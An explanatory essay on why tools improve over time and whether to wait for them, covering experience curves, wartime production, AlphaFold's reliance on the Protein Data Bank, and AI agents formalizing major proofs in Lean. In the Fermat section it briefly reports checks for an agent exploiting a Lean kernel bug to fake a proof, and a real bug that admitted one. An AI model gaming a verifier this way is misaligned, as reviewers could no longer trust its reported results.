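Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and several other laws on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given past year and checked its forecasts against the later data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a planner gains more from knowing a particular tool's record than from choosing the right law.

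The laws forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose total production is x = A·e^(gt), where A is another constant and g is the growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = w·g. For example, if cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years, then cost falls 20% every two years. A graph of cost against time looks exactly the same whether time or production caused the fall. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out earlier, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely in their data.

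More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly better, and when one law forecast too high, the other usually did too. The choice between them hardly matters to someone who only wants a forecast. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treated falling costs as a steady trend with random shocks and tested this approach on 53 technologies. The method estimates how far off a forecast is likely to be, which is useful to anyone planning a wait, but it can't predict what would happen to the trend if people stopped buying the technology.

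### Evidence from war production

Separating the two causes requires a case where production did not grow steadily. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used US military production during the Second World War. Output rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell, so total production and time no longer moved together. In peacetime, falling costs can also cause higher production, because lower prices bring in more buyers. The war removed this effect because the military bought tanks and aircraft to meet its needs in battle.

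Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling fairly steadily, so the rate of production did not drive the improvement. The remaining candidates were accumulated experience and the passing of time, and Lafond and colleagues estimated both effects together in three sets of data.

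| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of total production | Fall per month from time alone | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit, 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, over 500 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the military | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), again gives "roughly similar proportions". The first row is the most reliable because it combines many monthly series and held up in most of the checks. The third is weak because its experience effect disappeared when the authors gave each military branch its own time trend.

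The average also hides large differences between products. An earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down, and another found that much of the apparent learning in wartime shipyards came from better equipment. Factories were mostly making fixed designs in large numbers while research funding was growing, so the "half and half" result may not apply to tools such as sequencing machines, where whole new designs replace old ones. It is still good evidence that both causes matter.

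### One person waiting and a whole field waiting

The cause of the improvement hardly matters to a single laboratory, because its purchases are such a small part of total production that waiting barely affects how fast the tool improves. It matters a lot to a whole field, because if nobody buys the tool, the part of the improvement that comes from use stops.

Suppose a job would take 30 years with today's tools, and the tools double in speed every 2.5 years as long as other people keep using them. The table gives the earliest possible finish, in years from now, for a laboratory that waits while others keep using the tools, and for a field in which everyone waits and nobody uses them.

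| What improves the tool | One laboratory waits | The whole field waits |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Time and use, half each | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| Use only | 11.3 | 30 (no gain from waiting) |

In the middle row, the doubling time rises from 2.5 years to five when everyone stops, which doubles the break-even length from 3.6 years to 7.2. The field waits longer and still finishes six years later. In the bottom row, only the field's own work improves the tool, so waiting achieves nothing and the field should start at once.

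The problem is that each laboratory sees only the first column. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers often hold off because they expect a better version soon, and returned to the subject in *On technological expectations*, a chapter of his book *Inside the Black Box* (1983). A firm that seems irrationally slow to adopt a new machine may be making a sensible choice given its expectations. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for this. If governments promise faster innovation, firms may therefore put off buying, since a machine bought today will lose its value sooner.

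Kennedy's incentive trap for starships has the same structure, except that here waiting can slow the improvement people are waiting for. A buyer willing to overpay can break the deadlock. The military did this in wartime because it couldn't wait. In the Human Genome Project, government agencies paid for pilot sequencing at prices they considered too high for the main job, so laboratories kept using and improving the tools while the main job waited. The 1988 committee wrote that without a special effort, the full sequence would not be available "for many decades, if ever".

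## Protein structures before and after AlphaFold

A gene's DNA sequence gives the order of the amino acids in a protein, so cheap DNA sequencing has given biologists billions of protein sequences. The chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Structures remained slow and expensive to find long after sequences became cheap. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system built by Google's sister company DeepMind, began to predict many of them accurately from the sequence. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 on the results of earlier laboratory work, much of which the predictions then made look unnecessary.

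### How laboratories find a structure

According to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*, X-ray crystallography had produced 87% of the known structures by the early 2010s. Researchers put the protein's gene into microbes, purify the protein the microbes make, and get it to form a crystal. They fire X-rays at the crystal and record how strongly the rays scatter in each direction. They use these measurements to calculate a map of the protein's electron density, then fit the atoms into it.

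The calculation also needs the phase of each scattered wave, meaning how far through its cycle the wave was when it arrived, and the detector can't record that. One way to solve this *phase problem* is molecular replacement. Researchers take a known structure that resembles the unknown one, calculate the phases it would have produced, and combine them with the measured strengths. This works only if the two structures are similar enough.

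Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which had produced 12% of the structures, uses a strong magnetic field to find which atoms lie close together. Electron microscopy, which combines images of many frozen copies of a protein, accounted for less than 1% then but has since become much more common.

Determining a single protein structure took months to years of painstaking work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). One example, reported in *Science* (2008), is GroEL, a large protein that helps others to fold. Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years on its structure in the early 1990s. By 2008, he thought his centre could solve something as complex in about two months. Supporters of large structure centres put the cost of one structure at about $250,000 in 2000 and $66,000 in 2008.

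At that rate, the cost halved about every four years. If working time fell equally fast, waiting would have saved time only on projects that took longer than nearly six years, so a laboratory with a typical structure to solve had no reason to wait.

### A decade on one protein

Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, had studied how signals cross cell membranes since his doctorate in the 1980s. His group worked on Af1503, a receptor from a microbe, because it was small and very stable. By 2010 they had X-ray data for the whole receptor (Lupas 2020, *Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503*), but they could not solve the phase problem by any method, even molecular replacement using NMR structures they had determined for separate parts of the protein.

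In 2020 Lupas was an assessor for CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest in which computational groups predict structures that nobody has yet published. One anonymous group was doing so well that another assessor said it must either be close to solving the problem or have cheated. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lupas's group responded by entering Af1503 as a target, since nobody could cheat on a structure that had not yet been determined.

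The anonymous group was DeepMind. Its model scored about 82 out of 100, compared with about 55 for the next best. The other models had the right overall shape, but too many details were wrong for molecular replacement. Lupas's team fitted its ten-year-old data in about half an hour with AlphaFold 2's model.

AlphaFold 2 clearly overtook the team's attempts to find the phases. If they had put the X-ray data away in 2010, they would have had the structure on the same day in 2020. They still had to make the protein, grow crystals and collect data, because the AlphaFold model supplied only the missing phases. It also modelled just one copy of the chain, whereas receptors of this kind work in pairs.

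Researchers in 2010 could not have known that better tools were coming. According to Lupas and colleagues, progress in CASP nearly stopped after its fifth round in 2002 and did not resume until 2016, and some people in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve structure prediction. A forecaster relying on those results would have expected no improvement.

### Two hundred million predictions

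AlphaFold 2 is fast as well as accurate. Jumper and colleagues reported that, excluding the initial database search, a single graphics chip takes about a minute to produce one model of a 384-amino-acid protein and about two hours for a 2,500-amino-acid protein. DeepMind has released predictions for some 200 million protein sequences, about a thousand times the number of structures that laboratories had determined in half a century.

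*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had determined structures for 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 2 gives its predictions a very high confidence score for 36% of all the amino acids and at least a moderate score for 58%. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, which experiments often cannot show either.

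### The Protein Structure Initiative

The US government had already funded a large programme with a similar goal, the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI). The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the NIH, ran it from 2000 to 2015 and tried to do for protein structures what the Human Genome Project had done for sequences. Proteins in the same family have similar shapes. The PSI's centres picked proteins from families with no known structure, so that modellers could use each new structure as a template for the rest of the family.

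The programme received about $70 million a year, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* (2013), or roughly $1 billion in total. RCSB PDB's *Structural Biology Highlights* puts the programme's output at nearly 7,000 structures. That is about $150,000 per structure, although the money also paid for new methods, such as robots that purify and crystallise proteins.

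In December 2007 a panel of outside biologists concluded that the large centres were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". It had three main complaints, all of which Science reported:

- Gene sequencing was turning up new protein families faster than the centres could solve structures, so the task had no end. A survey of DNA from the oceans had found that more than half of its protein families were new.
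- Models based on a relative's structure usually lacked the detail needed to work out what a protein does.
- Few biologists used the results. Janet Smith, who led the panel, said that nobody had needed to ask whether the human genome was worthwhile.

Supporters replied that most proteins belong to a few large families, and that the new structures had made more than 40,000 models possible. In 2010 the programme switched to proteins that biologists had asked for, and three years later the institute decided to close it. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer who had opposed the programme for years, said that a few hundred independent researchers would probably have chosen more relevant proteins with the same money.

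AlphaFold 2 seems to strengthen Petsko's case, because it does what the PSI hoped modellers would do, for many more proteins and in much finer detail. But in 2008 both sides judged the structures by what a biologist or a modeller could do with each one. Nobody quoted in the Science article mentioned using them to train a neural network. The variety the panel criticised was an advantage for that purpose. The PSI had produced only about 3,000 structures by then, but they included about 40% of all the structures that were unlike any already known.

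### What AlphaFold 2 needed from earlier work

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), where laboratories deposit the structures they solve, started in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. More than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the structures released up to the end of April 2018. The network predicted the positions of a protein's atoms, and the training program compared them with the experimental structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error. The main training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

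DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on proteins without known structures, but it needed the known structures to do so. An early version of the network, trained on the PDB, predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and its confident predictions supplied three quarters of the training examples for the final version.

The network also needs sequences, both for training and for each prediction. Proteins in different species that descend from a common ancestor usually keep nearly the same shape while their sequences drift apart. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often makes the protein less stable until the other changes to compensate. For example, position 20 may carry a positive charge and position 75 a negative one in some species, with the charges reversed in others. The two positions probably changed together because they attract each other, which would mean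 they are close together in the folded protein.

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers had wanted to predict which positions in a protein touch by finding positions that tend to change together. The early results were poor because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. From about 2010, new methods considered all the pairs at once and could separate real contacts from these indirect links. In 2017 neural networks made the predicted contacts much more accurate and began to be used to predict distances, and by 2018 the leading groups were using this approach.

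AlphaFold 2 builds on it in four steps:

1. A search program finds related sequences in databases and lines them up, with one species' version in each row.
2. The network works on this alignment together with a second table that has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, and passes information back and forth between the two. It checks the pairs in threes, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
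3. Another part of the network turns the result into a position for every atom except hydrogen.
4. The network takes its own answer as a new input and repeats the process to refine it.

The databases hold billions of sequences, many of them from DNA in soil and seawater. Jumper and colleagues tested how much AlphaFold 2 relied on two of these large collections. Removing either one lowered its average score by less than one point out of 100. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20 points each. Accuracy drops sharply when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and additional sequences beyond about 100 help only a little. The 2007 panel had cited ocean surveys as evidence that the PSI's task was endless, but that kind of data later improved the predictions.

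Developers also needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. In the early 1990s several groups claimed success, but some had probably predicted structures they already knew. CASP, held every two years since 1994, prevents this. Experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved but not published, or are about to solve, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

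The main score, GDT-TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If the four percentages are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the score is 82.5. A score near 20 is little better than chance, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and a model that scores above 95 is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

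In 2018 the best scores for the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, and the first version of AlphaFold came top. DeepMind redesigned it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets. Rival teams used the same public data and did much worse, so the data alone were not enough. Decades of work and "many billions of dollars" of public money had produced the data, but Lupas and colleagues wondered whether people could have solved the problem without neural networks.

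### Would fewer structures have been enough?

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with open code and trained it from scratch on about 132,000 different structures, matching the original's accuracy. They then trained it again on much smaller sets, in short runs whose results are best compared with each other. They scored the results with lDDT, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model reproduces the distances between nearby parts of the protein.

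| Training structures | Share of the full set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| About 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10,000, chosen at random | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 0.76% | 0.64 |
| 2,000, from 5% of the known types of fold | 1.5% | about 0.6 |

The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 protein chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. A better network trained on a thousand structures did about as well, though on different test proteins.

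This weakens the claim that AlphaFold 2 needed every structure in the archive. On this measure, more than nine tenths of the structures added only about two hundredths of a point. But the small runs also depended on the large archive, because DeepMind had designed the network with all of it available. Each run also had the full sequence databases. Ahdritz and colleagues warned that networks trained so briefly do not learn the rarer shapes or finer physical detail that a fully trained one picks up.

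The random samples also came from an archive that already covered most types of fold. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept only a tenth of the fold types, a model trained on the remaining 6,400 or so chains did worse than one trained on 5,000 chosen at random from the full set. The comparison is rough because the test proteins differed, but it suggests that the variety of structures mattered more than their number. The first 10,000 structures that laboratories solved would probably have been a worse training set than a random 10,000 from 2018. By the same reasoning, the PSI's unusual structures were probably worth more for training than their small share of the archive suggests. The runs do not show how much more, because none of them specifically left out the PSI's structures.

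### One structure and the whole archive

Removing any single structure from the 132,000 would have made no measurable difference to AlphaFold 2. A laboratory that skipped a structure in 2010 and looked up the prediction ten years later would usually have lost little besides time. Sometimes, though, the delay would have mattered a great deal. The structure of HIV's protease, an enzyme the virus needs, led to the first protease inhibitors for treating AIDS, which patients needed long before AlphaFold existed.

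If every laboratory had waited for a better tool, AlphaFold would have had no archive of structures to train on. Similarly, a laboratory can wait for cheaper sequencing without loss only if others keep buying the machines. But structural biologists solved each structure for its own sake, not to improve a tool, and the training set was a by-product. The same can happen with libraries of formal proofs, which people write to check particular theorems and developers later use to train AI.

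When the archive held nearly 90,000 structures, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that determining them all again might cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, at about $70,000 each even with the most efficient methods. At that price, AlphaFold 2's 132,000 training structures would cost about $9 billion, and the set of 10,000 would cost $700 million. Even with enough money, the archive could not have been built quickly. In 2011, after decades of improvements in equipment, laboratories worldwide deposited 9,250 structures, more than in the archive's first 25 years combined.

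*Structural biology data archiving* puts the cost of keeping a structure permanently available in the PDB at about 1% of the cost of determining it. Some biologists used to release their structures only on request, and sometimes not at all, until depositing them became a condition of publication. Unreleased structures may have answered their owners' questions, but they couldn't be used to train AlphaFold 2.

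### How good are the predictions?

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested the predictions against raw experimental results instead of finished structures. For each of 102 recently deposited crystal structures, they recalculated the density map without using the deposited structure, to avoid biasing the map towards it. They then compared the map with both AlphaFold's prediction and the deposited structure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56 and the deposited structures 0.86.

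A protein can bend a little from one crystal to another, so some disagreement is normal. To measure how much, Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein was packed differently. The last row of the table gives these pairs, and the other rows group amino acids by AlphaFold's confidence score, which runs from 0 to 100.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Typical error (ångströms) | Share wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
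|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score is therefore informative, but even the most confident predictions differ from experiment about twice as much as two experiments differ from each other. An error of one ångström hardly matters to someone comparing distant relatives, but it can mislead someone designing a drug to fit a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out and often do the protein's chemical work. At least 7% of the side chains AlphaFold predicted with reasonable confidence clearly conflicted with the experimental map, compared with 2% between pairs of crystals.

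"AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination" recommended treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the important details by experiment. The 102 proteins it examined were also easier than average for AlphaFold, which was very confident about 86% of their amino acids but only 36% of those in human proteins.

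### What experimenters did next

The economists Hill and Stein (2026) found that the rate of experimental structure determination has remained almost unchanged since July 2021, when DeepMind released the first large set of AlphaFold predictions. The rate should have fallen if predictions had replaced experiments. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of their work, reports that experimenters also did not noticeably shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, as they would if it were taking over the easy cases. The archive where laboratories deposit structures grew from nearly 200,000 entries in 2022 to about 245,000 in 2025.

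Crystallographers instead use the predictions as starting models for molecular replacement, as Lupas did. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, this has worked where every model from the PDB had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a program built by Terwilliger and others that uses a prediction to get a first density map, improves the model with the map, and gives the improved model back to AlphaFold for a better prediction.

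Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that this help leads to more structures, estimating that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit them at a 45% to 49% higher rate. It also found that their structures are more unusual but have lower resolution. According to seongokryu's summary in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the study matched these researchers with similar ones who had not adopted AlphaFold 2 and compared how the two groups' output changed.

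The two findings are hard to reconcile if AlphaFold caused the whole increase. If a fifth of structural biologists adopted it and each then produced 45% more, the total would rise by about 9%, unless the others produced less. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, and laboratories that were already expanding may have been quicker to adopt a new tool. Innovation Growth Lab says its findings are not conclusive. The total is the better guide to whether AlphaFold has sped up the field, and so far it has barely changed.

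One likely reason is Amdahl's law. AlphaFold helps researchers solve the phase problem faster, but they still have to make the protein, purify it, grow crystals and collect data. Lupas had finished all of that before 2010, so AlphaFold saved him far more time than it would save someone starting a new protein today.

AlphaFold's effects on the choice of topics are easier to find. According to NBER's summary of their work, Hill and Stein found more research on previously unstudied proteins. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) measured new and active ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. It explains its results by arguing that AlphaFold introduced new concepts mainly among computational researchers, while its predictions revived old topics that had stalled for lack of a structure. Electron microscopy changed the field as a whole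 more, because experimenters everywhere adopted it.

### Where the models still fall short

AlphaFold 2 does badly on proteins that have few known relatives or whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. It also predicts one shape for each sequence, although some proteins change shape when conditions change. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes retraining the AlphaFold 2 network on structures chosen so that it never saw a protein's alternative shape. The retrained network predicted 57% of the alternative shapes correctly, but most of these were small or moderate changes, and it consistently failed on proteins that refold into something very different. Networks with other designs have had the same trouble.

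AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts these large changes correctly, but Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, traced some of its successes to structures in its training set. In those cases a laboratory had already determined the structure, and the network was partly reproducing it.

Much less data exists for other molecules. When Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, the PDB held only 1,664 structures of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions from DNA to the cell's protein-making machinery. That is more than the 1,000 in their smallest protein training set, but RNA folds by different rules. Solving a new type of RNA fold today adds far more to what a network can learn than solving another ordinary protein.

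## Formal proofs written by people and then by AI, 2024 to 2026

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had put in the Protein Data Bank for other purposes. Mathematicians are deliberately building a comparable resource by rewriting proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step of a proof). In three of their best-known projects, people worked for at least a year and a half before an AI system reached the main theorem in days or weeks.

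### What it means to formalize a proof

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a form that a proof assistant can check. For example, to prove in the proof assistant Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines a number n as even if n = r + r for some whole number r. The person then writes the two even numbers as r + r and s + s and rearranges their sum into (r + s) + (r + s), which has the required form. A textbook would leave the rearrangement to the reader, but Lean needs the rules of addition that allow it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

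In Lean, an author who can't yet prove a step can type "sorry" in its place. Lean then lets other proofs use the step but keeps a record of the gap. A project can therefore derive its main theorem early from unproved steps, then prove those steps in any order until no "sorry" remains and the proof is complete.

One reason to write formal proofs is that people can't always check a proof themselves. Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, with hundreds of pages of argument and long computer calculations. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, referees at a leading journal spent years on the proof and still could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

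*Mathlib* is the shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. It has a little over two million lines, written by volunteers, and human reviewers check every addition. It covers only a small part of published mathematics, so a project must also formalize anything its proof needs that Mathlib lacks, which is often most of the work.

A *blueprint* is a step-by-step plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It splits the argument into small results and records how they depend on each other, so volunteers can each take one result and assume the ones it depends on. Writing one takes mathematical skill, because published proofs skip steps and the usual argument may rely on theory that Mathlib doesn't have.

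### The strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes up to x. A simple estimate is x / ln x. A better one, Li(x), is the area under the curve 1/ln t from t = 2 to t = x. There are 78,498 primes below a million; the simple estimate gives 72,382 and Li gives about 78,627. The strong version of the theorem limits how far Li can be from the truth:

|number of primes up to x − Li(x)| ≤ C·x·e^(−c·√(ln x))

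where C and c are positive constants. Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich led an open project to formalize it in Lean. After about 18 months, the volunteers had not yet reached the strong version.

The standard proof uses integrals along paths in the complex plane, and Mathlib had few tools for these. A group working on sphere packing had the same problem, and the two groups independently proved much the same theorem about rectangular paths.

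In 2025 Math, Inc., a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that its system Gauss had finished the strong version in three weeks. The company said that Gauss relied on a plan human mathematicians had written in ordinary language and on expert guidance as it worked. The volunteers' blueprint and code were also public by then. The three weeks are therefore much better evidence of how fast Gauss could finish a well-prepared project than of how fast it could have done all the work from a textbook.

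### Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest share of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In eight dimensions the answer is π⁴/384, about 25%, and an arrangement called the E8 lattice achieves it. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016 with a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had published in 2003. They had shown that a suitable function f puts a ceiling on the density of any packing:

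density ≤ (f(0) / f̂(0)) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2)

Here f̂ is the Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a combination of waves. f must be zero or negative at distances of 1 or more from the centre, and f̂ must never be negative. In eight dimensions the ball's volume is π⁴/6144, so a function with a ratio of 16 limits the density to at most π⁴/384, which proves that no packing is denser than E8. Viazovska found such a function by combining two others, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b.

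*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lean project that Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska launched in March 2024. By early 2026 the project had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definition of a packing, the statement of the main theorem and much of the theory of modular forms. Modular forms are the highly symmetric functions that Viazovska used to build a and b.

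The team had not yet proved in Lean that a and b behave as described under the Fourier transform. The argument bends a path of integration so that it touches the real line, where the functions being integrated are undefined. This is valid because those functions shrink to zero as the path comes straight down to the line, but no one had yet written that step in Lean.

In February 2026 Gauss filled the remaining gaps in five days, working directly from the team's blueprint and Lean code. The project grew from 20,000 lines to 80,000, which a later clean-up cut to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof was easier than tidying it. Gauss had written proofs hundreds of lines long that will be hard to maintain, and had also proved the trivial fact that 4 = 2 + 2. It tended to repeat a local argument where a person would have turned it into a reusable lemma. One of the paper's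 seven authors works for Math, Inc., which built Gauss.

Gauss then formalized the solution in 24 dimensions in about two weeks, working from the published paper with no blueprint for that case. The nearly two years of human work on dimension 8 probably saved more time than the difference of about nine days between the two runs. The human team had defined a packing for any number of dimensions, and the Cohn–Elkies bound also holds in any dimension, so the second run could build on the first. The comparison suggests that by early 2026 a blueprint still helped Gauss but was no longer necessary.

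### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading an effort to formalize a proof of the theorem, with £1 million from a British research council over five years. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, using a modern route that differs from Wiles's.

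On 4 September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, announced a complete proof in Lean. Its researchers had started the run on 7 August, and Claude agents proved the last open step on 17 August. The proof contains about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p. The numbers define a particular elliptic curve, the Frey curve, which would have very strange properties.
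2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that the symmetries of the curve's points of order p cannot break down into simpler pieces.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that it matches a modular form. The argument starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet shows that there must then be a matching form at "level 2", a very restrictive kind of symmetry. No such forms exist at that level, so the numbers a, b and c can't exist either.

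According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents built on Mathlib, Buzzard's project and flt-regular, an earlier project that proves the theorem for a class of exponents known as regular primes. Step 1 follows Buzzard's blueprint. Of the repository's more than 60,000 files, 106 are adapted from Buzzard's project and flt-regular. Humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon.

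Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The run that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, much like a blueprint's, from which agents choose what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group's account, attributes the earlier failures to the lack of such a graph. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only change. Anthropic's account doesn't support that, because the team also used a new system for running many agents together, and about 7% of the final proof (not counting automatically generated text) came from the failed attempts.

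The agents underestimated how fast they would progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent proved in two hours and 16 minutes a step that another had expected to take weeks.

The run produced about six billion output tokens, the units of text in which a model writes. The Next Web priced these at $300,000, using the public rate for a comparable model. This figure is only illustrative, because it leaves out the text the agents read, the failed attempts and the staff, and Anthropic pays less than list price for its own model. Buzzard wondered on his blog whether the company had spent more than his £1 million. Smaller theorems need much less. Anthropic says that three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's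 theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Who has checked it

Prove2Me checks each theorem separately and assumes the statements that the theorem depends on. Anthropic therefore recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project. It also ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the final statement is the real theorem and that the proof uses no extra axioms. Nanoda, a separate version of Lean's kernel in a different programming language, accepted the proof too.

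Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he compiled the code and ran comparator on it successfully, using a large machine that Anthropic lent him. The Next Web reports that he also looked for cheating, since an agent could in principle exploit a bug in Lean to prove anything. An AI agent picked out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and Buzzard read the hundred or so lines it found, which were harmless. His concern was reasonable, because five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a very short fake proof of the same theorem. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another, so nanoda's agreement is strong evidence that the proof is valid.

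These checks show whether the final theorem follows from the axioms. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) examined the intermediate steps, using one AI agent to compare selected results with the published papers and a second to challenge the first one's report. Some of the Lean versions were narrower than the originals. For example, the 1995 exposition defines a modular curve through equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean proof only requires certain coefficients to match, and Asher found no formal link between the two. He found no mathematical error. The difference matters mainly to people who want to reuse the steps, and Anthropic warns in its notes against citing these steps as formalizations of the general theorems.

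### The same theorem in 29 hours

By November, Anthropic had improved on its own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A Russian trade report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes a second run with 1,000 agents on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They finished in 28.7 hours, using about a third as many output tokens as the first run. Their proof was a seventh as long, but at nearly two million lines it was still almost as long as all of Mathlib.

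The agents used a shared database and ordinary programming tools that Anthropic gave them, not Prove2Me. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up tables to assign tasks and record results. After about 27 minutes the agents had proved three statements. The lead agent then set aside the 47 that its helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. Near the end, about 750 agents worked on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, splitting it into 2,418 smaller tasks. An agent had earlier estimated a less than 1% chance of finishing that part.

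The contrast with August is less dramatic than it looks, because the second group was much larger and started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 steps towards it), an outline of the argument, the definitions and 47 lemmas from earlier work. Choosing correct statements had been a large part of the first run, in which agents caught several false ones before anyone tried to prove them. These details also come secondhand from the company. Still, the run is a good example of how quickly enabling work can be overtaken, since the platform that made the August proof possible was no longer necessary three months later.

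### How much of the human work the AI used

| Proof | What the AI had | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, Gauss, 2025 | A human-written plan and expert guidance; the volunteers' work was public | 3 weeks |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8, Gauss, February 2026 | Mathlib, the blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean | 5 days |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24, Gauss, 2026 | The published paper, probably with the dimension 8 code to build on | About 2 weeks |
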